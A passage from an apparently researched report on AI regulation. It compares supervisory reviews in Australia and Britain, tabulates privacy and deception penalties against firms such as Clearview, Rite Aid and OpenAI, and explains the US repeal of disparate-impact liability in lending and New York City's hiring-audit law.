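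Answers from British firms suggest the same. In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms which regulations most constrained their use of AI. Firms put data protection and privacy first, followed by rules on resilience, cybersecurity and third parties, and then the Consumer Duty, all of which also apply to firms that don't use AI.

Fairness also has old law behind it, which counts against this explanation. Australian licensing law required licensees to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly" long before ASIC's review, and discrimination statutes are older still. If the age of the law explained the difference, the 23 licensees should have had as much to show on fairness as on privacy.

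How precisely the law specifies a firm's duties seems to matter more. Privacy and security rules cover things a compliance officer can list, such as who has access to a file, how long the firm keeps it and whom to notify after a leak. A duty to act fairly doesn't specify that a firm must compare a model's error rates for men and women, so the firm can believe it complies without ever having checked them.

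The British figure on leakage testing fits this explanation. Almost any firm will have passwords, access rules and a privacy policy, but testing an AI system for leaks requires a new procedure, and only about half of the firms reported one. That is close to the 12 of 23 Australian licensees that mentioned fairness in their AI documents. The two figures come from different countries, years and questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that privacy and security have a smaller lead when a supervisor asks about controls designed for AI.

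AI principles may have done more for fairness than for security. The 12 Australian licensees that wrote about fairness did so in documents about AI, and Singapore's banks developed their fairness assessments after the central bank had issued principles and helped design a test. A bank's security department would carry on much as before if the bank's AI principles stopped mentioning security, but those principles may well be the only instruction anyone there has to test for fairness.

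### What happened to the firms

None of the reviews and surveys described here ended with a penalty for a named firm, and they were not designed to. ASIC's case studies do not name the licensees, and when ASIC released the review it promised enforcement against misconduct "if appropriate and where necessary". Its later work on AI appears to have included security. Unsigned research notes titled *ASIC*, which are weak evidence, record an open letter of May 2026 that urged boards to strengthen their cyber defences against frontier AI models.

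Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that Britain's FCA will tighten supervision and enforcement after detecting failings at more than 200 firms. Lawyers who advise on compliance have a commercial reason to expect a crackdown, and their warnings don't show that the FCA has brought any cases.

| Supervisor and date | Values examined | Asked about fairness? | Main gap | Consequence |
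|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC, October 2024 | Privacy, security, fairness, transparency, accountability | Yes, including follow-up questions on bias | Very few licensees raised bias or said they tested for it; none had specific arrangements for contesting AI decisions | Anonymous findings, questions for firms to ask themselves, continued monitoring |
| Bank of England and FCA, November 2024 | Perceived risks, accountability | Yes, as one risk on a list | Responsibility often split among three or more people or bodies | None for individual firms |
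| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026 | Security, governance, third-party risk | DIGIT reports no result | Only about half monitor continuously, test for leakage or review systems periodically | None for individual firms |
| FCA, October 2026 | Treatment of customers, accountability, resilience | Through the Consumer Duty | Firms had struggled to see how existing rules apply to AI | Examples of good and poor practice, with closer supervision expected |
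| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, 2024 and 2025 | Privacy, data security, governance | Not as unequal treatment of groups | 4 of 24 organisations had not assessed privacy effects in 2025 | No breaches found |

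## Which AI failings have led to penalties?

Most public penalties over AI have come from data protection regulators in Europe and, in the United States, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. These are not the authorities that review banks' controls. Of 20 actions between 2022 and 2026, nine were mainly about privacy and ten about misleading claims or content. Only one, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, was mainly about unequal errors and poor security. The privacy fines were by far the largest, but firms seem to have paid few of them, if any.

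### Twenty actions from 2022 to 2026

The table lists only public actions that named the firm and led to a fine, a judgment, or a binding order or undertaking. The actions all concerned either what an AI system did or what a firm said about its AI. Each authority's decision counts separately and appears under the value that seems to have mattered most in the case. "Honesty" means truthful claims about a product, which AI principles usually treat as part of transparency.

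| Date | Action | Main value | Legal basis | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and Sept 2024 | France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands against Clearview AI (four actions) | Privacy | EU data protection law | Fines of nearly €100m in all | Clearview ignored the fines |
| May 2022 | UK against Clearview AI | Privacy | UK data protection law | £7.5m fine, enforcement notice | Still in the courts |
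| Dec 2023 | FTC against Rite Aid | Fairness and security | FTC Act and an earlier FTC order | Five-year ban, deletion of algorithms, security programme | Settled |
| Mar 2024 | SEC against Delphia and Global Predictions (two actions) | Honesty | Rules for investment advisers | $400,000 in all | Settled |
| Sept 2024 | Ireland against X | Privacy | EU data protection law | End to training on EU users' posts | Agreed in court |
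| Nov 2024 | Italy against OpenAI | Privacy | EU data protection law | €15m fine, publicity campaign | Annulled in 2026 |
| Nov 2024 | FTC against Evolv | Honesty | FTC Act | Order | Settled |
| Dec 2024 | FTC against Rytr | Honesty | FTC Act | Ban on an AI service for writing reviews | Set aside by the FTC in 2025 |
| Dec 2024 | FTC against IntelliVision | Honesty, about fairness | FTC Act | Order | Settled |
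| Jan 2025 | FTC against DoNotPay | Honesty | FTC Act | Order | The FTC still defends it |
| Jan 2025 | Italy against DeepSeek | Privacy | EU data protection law | Ban | Still in force in March 2026 |
| Apr 2025 | Italy against Luka, maker of Replika | Privacy | EU data protection law | €5m fine, order to comply | Challenged in court |
| 2025 | FTC against Workado | Honesty | FTC Act | Order, no payment | Final |
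| 2025 | FTC against Click Profit | Honesty | FTC Act | Over $20m in judgments | Amount collected unclear |
| 2026 | FTC against Air AI | Honesty | FTC Act | $18m judgment, ban on selling business opportunities | $50,000 to pay |
| Aug 2026 | FTC against Cox Media Group and two partners | Honesty | FTC Act | $930,000 | Final |

The table is a selection, so it can't show how common each kind of penalty is worldwide. It favours well-known firms and authorities that announce their cases in press releases. It omits China, where regulators often publicly name firms or order them to fix or suspend a service, according to Financier Worldwide's *Regulating AI and enforcing privacy laws through landmark cases and regulatory practice* (2026). It also omits discrimination cases in lending and hiring, such as the one against the student lender Earnest, which makes penalties for unfairness look rarer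 than they are. Action under the new safety laws for frontier developers is not included either.

### Privacy fines are large and hard to collect

Five of the nine privacy actions were against Clearview AI, a US company that copies pictures of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces. It says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Regulators in four EU countries found that it had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to Fortune (2024), the Dutch authority imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, banned the use of Clearview and warned its clients of "hefty fines". Greece fined Clearview €20 million after one woman complained that the company had not properly answered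 her request to see her data, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*.

Clearview ignored the European fines and kept operating (PPC Land, *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*). In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could in principle go to prison.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal scheduled the case for three days in October 2026, and its judgment appears to be pending.

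More than four years after the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview, the courts are still deciding whether the Commissioner had the power to do so. UK data protection law can cover a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone. According to its opponents, it also argues that the law does not cover services it provides to foreign states (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). One of those opponents, the charity Privacy International, replies that only states themselves can claim such an exemption. If the Commissioner wins, the first tribunal must still hear Clearview's appeal on the substance (A&O Shearman, *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*).

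Jurisdiction also decided the case against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the service ten days later. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million on five grounds:

- OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante.
- It had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data.
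- Its privacy policy told people too little.
- It did not check users' ages.
- It had not run a publicity campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023.

The Rome court annulled the fine without deciding whether any of these accusations was true (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU base in one country answers chiefly to that country's regulator for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base.

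The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge ruled that, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision when the base was established, it should have passed the whole case to Ireland. Other regulators had already sent their files to Ireland.

Another Italian case concerns Replika, a companion chatbot that can act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. In Garante privacy's *AI*, the authority says that in February 2023 Replika's US maker, Luka, had not identified a legal basis for using personal data and had no way of checking ages, though it claimed to exclude minors. Its newer age checks were still deficient. EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities, also cites the rule against using more data than necessary. Luka was fined €5 million and challenged the fine in court.

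None of the seven privacy fines in the table is therefore known to have been paid. Fines are also rare. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites official figures showing that 1.3% of GDPR cases of all kinds between 2018 and 2023 ended in a monetary penalty. In 2025 Portugal's authority opened 3,201 processes and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. The same article reports a claim by noyb, a critic of the Irish regulator, that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, though firms may yet pay fines that are under appeal.

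Privacy measures other than fines have done more to change what firms do. Within weeks of the Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Italy's ban on the Chinese service DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. Such orders can stop a practice within the month, while court challenges to a fine can take years. But if a case ends in a private agreement or an undertaking, other firms learn less about what the law requires than they would from a judgment.

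PPC Land also reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start. This was a supervisory finding, and the report mentions no penalty.

### False claims about AI

Regulators call it "AI washing" when a firm invents or exaggerates its use of AI. The SEC brought its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had advertised that it used AI to spot promising companies and trends early, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The SEC found these statements false and misleading. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties, including $225,000 from Delphia, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*.

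In a later settlement over claims of automated AI trading, the SEC also charged the chief executive and a board member, according to Seward & Kissel (2024). Some more recent cases have involved criminal charges against company officers. This work continued after the US administration changed in 2025. In May that year, senior SEC officials called rooting out AI washing an immediate priority, according to DLA Piper's *SEC emphasizes focus on “AI washing” despite perceived enforcement slowdown* (2025).

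The FTC has brought more such cases. DLA Piper's later alert, *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), counts 13 between 2024 and May 2026. In seven of the last eight, the misleading claims were made to other businesses.

The FTC's case against Workado shows why deception is comparatively easy to prove. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Benesch, the FTC put the true figure at 53%, which is little better than chance. The FTC could judge Workado against its own advertising, without deciding how accurate such software should be. To penalise unfairness, a regulator first has to choose a measure of it and decide how large a gap is too large, as the Singapore example showed.

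Cox Media Group told small businesses that its "Active Listening" service used AI to pick up conversations through smart devices, with the speakers' consent, and aim advertisements at them. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to conversations and that Cox and two partners were reselling email lists at a markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the orders became final in August 2026 (FTC, 2026).

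Several of the larger sums came from schemes that promised buyers an income. Click Profit advertised an "AI-powered system" that would run online shops, but a fifth of its customers earned nothing after fees. FBA Machine made a similar promise and accepted a $15.7 million judgment, but the FTC suspended part of it because the defendants could not pay, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). Air AI's judgment was $18 million, but its operators will pay $50,000, about 0.3% of it, CFO Dive reports. Headline amounts are therefore an unreliable guide to what firms pay in deception cases, as they are in privacy cases. Unlike the firms in the privacy cases, these firms mostly settled, so there was no appeal to wait for.

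The FTC's limited powers help explain the small payments. When a complaint alleges only a breach of the FTC Act, the agency has to win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue in federal court before it can obtain money. DLA Piper notes that Cox's settlement avoided both steps.

### The Rytr reversal

A settlement can be undone, as happened with Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews among many other kinds of text. In 2024 the FTC argued that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people and that the service was unfair in itself. Rytr accepted a ban on offering any review-generating service, and the commissioners approved the order in December 2024 over two dissents. A year later, with one of the dissenters as chairman, the FTC set the order aside.

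The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal and a political reason for setting aside its order against Rytr. The legal reason is that the complaint described no violation. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of users who meant to deceive. A supplier can be liable for helping others to deceive if it writes the misleading material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that its customers will use the product to deceive. The FTC decided that none of these applied to Rytr. The political reason is that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation.

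The legal argument is serious, and someone who disliked the Action Plan could still accept it. But the procedure was one-sided, because Rytr consented to the reversal and so nobody in the case had a reason to defend the ban. Other FTC orders over AI can be reviewed in the same way, which makes them less permanent than they look.

Despite the reversal, the FTC says in the same document that it will keep acting against firms that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and it cites its order against DoNotPay as an example. DiResta calls this a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against deception.

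In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader view of deception. Its draft policy statement warns that an AI company may deceive users if it secretly steers a system's output towards goals they would not expect. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that this could include changes made to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. A company could reduce the risk by disclosing the change prominently. Even so, a rule about honesty could hinder a developer that adjusts a system's output to treat groups more equally.

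### Has anyone paid for an insecure AI system?

No firm in the table paid a penalty because its AI system was insecure. OpenAI came closest, since ChatGPT exposed information about its users, but the Garante charged it with failing to report the breach. The Rome judgment does not list a violation of the GDPR's separate duty to keep data secure, and the court annulled the fine.

The Evolv case belongs under deception rather than security. The company sold AI-powered scanners for screening people, and its entry in the FTC's case list concerns false claims about how well they worked.

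The table may understate penalties for security failings. If thieves steal the customer records behind a chatbot, the regulator will probably record an ordinary data breach, not an AI case. The Australian and British evidence showed that security has a strong position inside firms, and the table suggests that this position does not depend on many penalties for insecure AI.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid's case involved failings in both fairness and security. From 2012 to 2020, the chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or causing other trouble. Two suppliers helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system alerted staff when it found a match.

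Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the complaint the FTC filed in December 2023. The system sometimes matched a customer with somebody enrolled in its database thousands of miles away, or flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees followed people, searched them, told them to leave, called the police and accused them in front of family and friends. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the technology and discouraged its staff from mentioning it.

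False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had not asked its suppliers whether they had, and did not track the rate of false matches afterwards, which would have left it unable to notice the disparity.

The security charge went back to an FTC order on data security that Rite Aid had accepted in 2010. The order required the company to make sure that its suppliers protected customers' personal data. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did many of its checks on suppliers orally and kept no supporting documents, even for some suppliers it had rated "high risk".

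| | Facial recognition | Data security |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The FTC Act's general ban on unfair practices | Breach of the 2010 order |
| Prohibition | No facial recognition for surveillance for five years | No misleading statements about security or privacy |
| Duties | Safeguards for any automated biometric system, and an end to its use if Rite Aid can't control the risks | A security programme that covers suppliers and is overseen by top executives |
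| Outside checks | Notice to customers, and written answers to their complaints | Independent assessments, and yearly certification by the chief executive |
| Deletion | The images and any algorithms developed from them | Biometric data within five years of collection |

Rite Aid received the heavier remedy under the vaguer law. No statute required it to compare false matches between neighbourhoods, but it lost the use of its facial recognition system under the general ban on unfair practices. Its security duty had been in writing for 13 years, and on that issue the new order mostly added better ways to check compliance.

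Unequal error rates were only one reason for Rite Aid's five-year ban. The complaint also cited poor images, untrained staff and a lack of testing. False accusations would have harmed customers even if the errors had been spread evenly across racial groups, though the racial disparity was one factor that made the failure worse. The FTC's announcement mentions no fine, and Rite Aid was going through bankruptcy at the time. The commissioners voted three to none.

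### Deleting the model as well as the data

The order to destroy algorithms removes a commercial benefit that a firm could keep if it only had to delete data. If a firm trains a face-matching model on photographs it had no right to use, and a regulator makes it delete only the photographs, the firm keeps the model and most of the benefit. Under an order to delete the model too, the firm has to trace which models and products it developed from the data, destroy them, and tell others who hold copies to do the same.

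The FTC had used this remedy before, for instance in 2021 against the photo app Everalbum, which it accused of using people's photographs without proper consent. Rite Aid's case went further, because most of the alleged harm came from what the system did once it was running.

Deletion orders harm some businesses more than others. At the time of the order, Rite Aid sold medicines, which it could do without facial recognition. Clearview sells little besides facial recognition, and it argues that the British order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Deletion therefore threatens Clearview far more than a fine it can ignore, but only if a court can make it obey.

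Deletion would be harder to apply to a large language model. The developer may have trained it on billions of documents, only a small share of which were unlawful to use, and there is no simple way to remove the influence of just those documents. A regulator would have to choose between destroying an extremely expensive product and accepting a weaker remedy. Deletion also does little to address a lawfully trained model that treats one group worse than others. In that case, the useful order is to stop using the model or correct it.

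### Do privacy and security dominate?

The claim is half right for penalties. Privacy accounts for nine of the 20 actions and nearly all of the large fines. Honesty accounts for ten actions, and its lead is larger when counted by firm. Twelve firms faced action over honesty and five over privacy, because five of the privacy actions were against Clearview. Security was part of the Rite Aid case and a minor part of the one against OpenAI, but did not feature in any others.

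These totals depend on which cases are counted. Adding every FTC case in DLA Piper's count would put honesty further ahead, while a full search of European decisions might favour privacy. The outcomes are more informative. Most of the honesty cases ended in settlements that required modest payments and still stand, whereas courts or the firms themselves have so far kept most of the privacy fines from having much effect.

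Regulators also address fairness through rules against deceptive claims. The FTC acted against IntelliVision because the company advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without the evidence to support that claim. If IntelliVision had sold the same software without the claim, the FTC would have had no basis for this charge, even if the software was biased.

All 20 actions relied on data protection, consumer or securities law, or on an earlier order under such a law, and none penalised a breach of AI principles as such. The IntelliVision case shows how a published principle could become enforceable in the United States if it makes a factual claim that a regulator can check. A firm that says "We test every model for racial bias once a year" but skips the tests has deceived people who relied on that statement. A regulator can check almost nothing in "We believe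 in fair AI", so firms that take legal advice have a reason to keep their principles vague.

A non-binding text did decide one of the cases, in the company's favour. The Rome court based its ruling against the Garante largely on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board about what happens when a company moves its base. The judge called the opinion soft law but treated it as an authoritative guide because it interpreted a binding regulation. A company's own AI principles usually don't do that.

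## What happened to fairness rules in lending and hiring?

American law on fairness is oldest and most specific in lending and hiring, but two of the rules most relevant to AI in those fields have lost force. In 2026, the federal government repealed the test for unintended discrimination in lending. New York City still requires employers to audit their hiring software for bias, but has hardly enforced the law. Illinois and Connecticut have meanwhile added duties for employers that use AI.

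### How disparate impact works

Suppose a lender's model favors applicants who have lived longer at their current address. The model doesn't use race as an input, but Black applicants in this market move more often, so it rejects a larger share of them. The lender could instead use a model based on whether applicants paid their rent on time.

| | Address model | Rent model |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved, out of 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 590 (59%) |
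| Black applicants approved, out of 500 | 210 (42%) | 270 (54%) |
| Black approval rate divided by white approval rate | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 3% | 3% |

Someone who brings a disparate-impact claim must first show a gap, here an approval rate for Black applicants that is 0.70 of the rate for white applicants. The lender can then defend the address model by showing that it serves a real business need, which it does if frequent movers default more. The claim can still succeed if another method would meet that need about as well with a smaller gap. The rent model has the same default rate and approves 60 more Black applicants and 10 fewer white ones, so the lender would probably lose. If the rent model doubled the default rate, the lender would probably win and could keep using the address model despite the gap, because the test doesn't require equal approval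 rates.

A claim of intentional discrimination is much harder to bring over the same model. The rejected applicants would need evidence, such as a candid email, that the lender used length of residence because it would keep Black people out. When software sets the weights from past data, there may be no such email because nobody chose them. An intent test also gives lenders a reason not to compare their approval rates by race, since a lender that never does so can't be accused of knowing about the gap and keeping the model anyway.

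### From guidance to repeal

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use a complex model. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told employers how to check hiring software for disparate impact and warned that they could be liable for tools bought from a vendor. Both documents interpreted decades-old statutes and created no new duties, so a later administration could withdraw them without Congress. The EEOC removed its document from its website in January 2025.

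In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations that include disparate-impact liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The order's main argument was that such liability pushes firms to consider race to balance their numbers. This is partly right, since a lender can't find the gap in the example without sorting its applicants by race. But the lender closed the gap by changing an input that had nothing to do with race, and the rent model applies the same rule to every applicant.

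The order in effect announced that the government would stop enforcing the rule. Lenders still had to obey it, and a later president could have revived enforcement by signing a new order. The CFPB then made the change harder to reverse by rewriting Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It proposed the new version in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. It adopted the rule as proposed and published it on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

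Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes:

- The rule effectively ends disparate impact as a basis for liability under the Act.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate. An advertisement that merely leaves some groups with a bad impression is no longer enough.
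- It stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that lenders have served badly.

The CFPB deleted its old references to the "effects test", the usual name for disparate impact in credit law, and added a sentence rejecting it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new sentence, which says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide" for such a test. Deletion alone would have left courts free to assume that the CFPB had no view.

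The rule that removed a duty to avoid unjustified gaps also limits what lenders may do voluntarily to close them. Previously, a bank that found a gap could have designed a special-purpose programme for the group it was turning away. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical account, says the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

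### Does the statute contain an effects test?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination only. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the agency's explanation of the rule notes that the Supreme Court has not found disparate-impact claims available under every anti-discrimination statute. Where the Court has allowed them, it has relied on wording about effects. The main employment statute, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, but the credit statute has no such phrase.

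Opponents reply that the statute does permit these claims, so the CFPB had no power to remove them. Their position has historical support. Regulation B recognised the effects test for decades and, according to its old text, the Act's legislative history showed that Congress had intended such a test. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a court gives more weight to the words of the statute or to how legislators and regulators understood them at the time.

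Two non-profit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB over its final Regulation B rule on 27 May 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also names Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, as a defendant. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the CFPB skipped required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the rule is invalid because of how Vought was appointed. A critic in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* says the CFPB admitted that it often lacked the data to quantify the rule's costs and benefits, and did not try to gather more.

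BLDS and SolasAI help lenders find and reduce bias in their credit models, so they stand to lose customers if lenders no longer have to test. This commercial motive doesn't weaken their legal argument. Their example also shows that a duty to test, unlike a promise of fairness alone, can create an industry with the money and standing to defend it.

No court has decided whether the repeal was lawful. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule took effect while the case was pending. Judge Beryl Howell gave the two sides until 12 January 2027 to finish filing written arguments, Consumer Finance Monitor reports, and a ruling before then is unlikely. Whoever loses will probably appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB.

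That creates a risk for the plaintiffs beyond losing this case. As things stand, a future CFPB could restore the effects test by writing another rule. But if the Supreme Court held that the Act never allowed such a test, only Congress could bring it back. If the plaintiffs won on procedure alone, the CFPB could reissue the same rule after correcting the procedural errors.

Lenders can still be held liable for disparate impact in some cases. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. State laws still apply, and regulators can sometimes use a general ban on unfair practices to act against systems that make more errors for some groups, as the FTC did with Rite Aid. Federal protection is weakest for loans unrelated to housing, such as credit cards, car loans and student loans.

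### What New York City requires of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, postponed the start twice and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. Before an employer uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion, it must do three things:

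- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year;
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website;
- tell candidates that it will use the tool.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so it is unclear how quickly the fines would add up. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500.

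An audit compares groups by race, sex and the two combined. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people the tool selected divided by the number who applied, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 120 of 400 white applicants (30%) and 25 of 100 Black applicants (25%), the impact ratio for Black applicants is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83.

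Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply. The city's law instead relies on job seekers to read the published results and avoid biased employers, and on employers to buy fairer tools because they fear bad publicity or a lawsuit under other laws.

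When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, which can hide a large gap at the top. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, it interviews no women.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

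In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

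The figures don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. One employer may therefore need an audit while another with the same software doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

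Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its site may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have an audit it would rather not publish. Of the 26 employers that answered when the study's organisers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

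Employers have a good reason not to publish a bad audit. Publishing a low ratio complies with the city's law, but it also gives rejected applicants evidence they could use to sue under federal or state law. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the city's fine instead. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also found one employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

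In the published audits that researchers found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which looks suspiciously good. The published audits can't show whether employers withheld unflattering results or most of the tools that reached an audit were reasonably fair on this measure.

### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, covers a larger collection and reports less favorable results. It includes all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, some of them posted by vendors. At least one ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always in a comparison that involved race.

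This is more consistent with the earlier study than it seems. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, roughly half of reports that size will contain at least one. One low ratio out of 30 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is biased, particularly when the group concerned is small.

A more serious problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation and report only how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they studied lacked this information for some applicants, and in several the excluded applicants far outnumbered the rest. They calculated the highest and lowest ratios possible given the missing data to show how much the exclusions could matter.

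Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 people applied without stating their race. If *x* applicants of unknown race all belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*).

The lower figure applies if the tool rejected all of the missing people, and the upper figure applies if it selected all of them. With the white selection rate kept at 30%, the results for Black applicants are as follows.

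| Assumption about the 50 missing applicants | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.83 |
| Ten are Black, and the tool rejected all ten | 25 of 110 (23%) | 0.76 |
| All are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 25 of 150 (17%) | 0.56 |
| All are Black, and the tool selected them all | 75 of 150 (50%) | 1.67 |

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme cases are very unlikely. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. That is still far more than the audits reported, but it is also a worst case, because it assumes the tool rejected all of a group's missing members.

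Other audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and allows invented test data when real data is too scarce. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which will show almost no difference between groups however the tool scores real applicants.

Compliance with the yearly audit requirement also seems to have fallen quickly. Gerchick and colleagues identified 25 audit reports for 2023 and found a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. Others posted a new audit at the old one's web address, and because the city keeps no central archive, the earlier results disappeared unless somebody had saved them.

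### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

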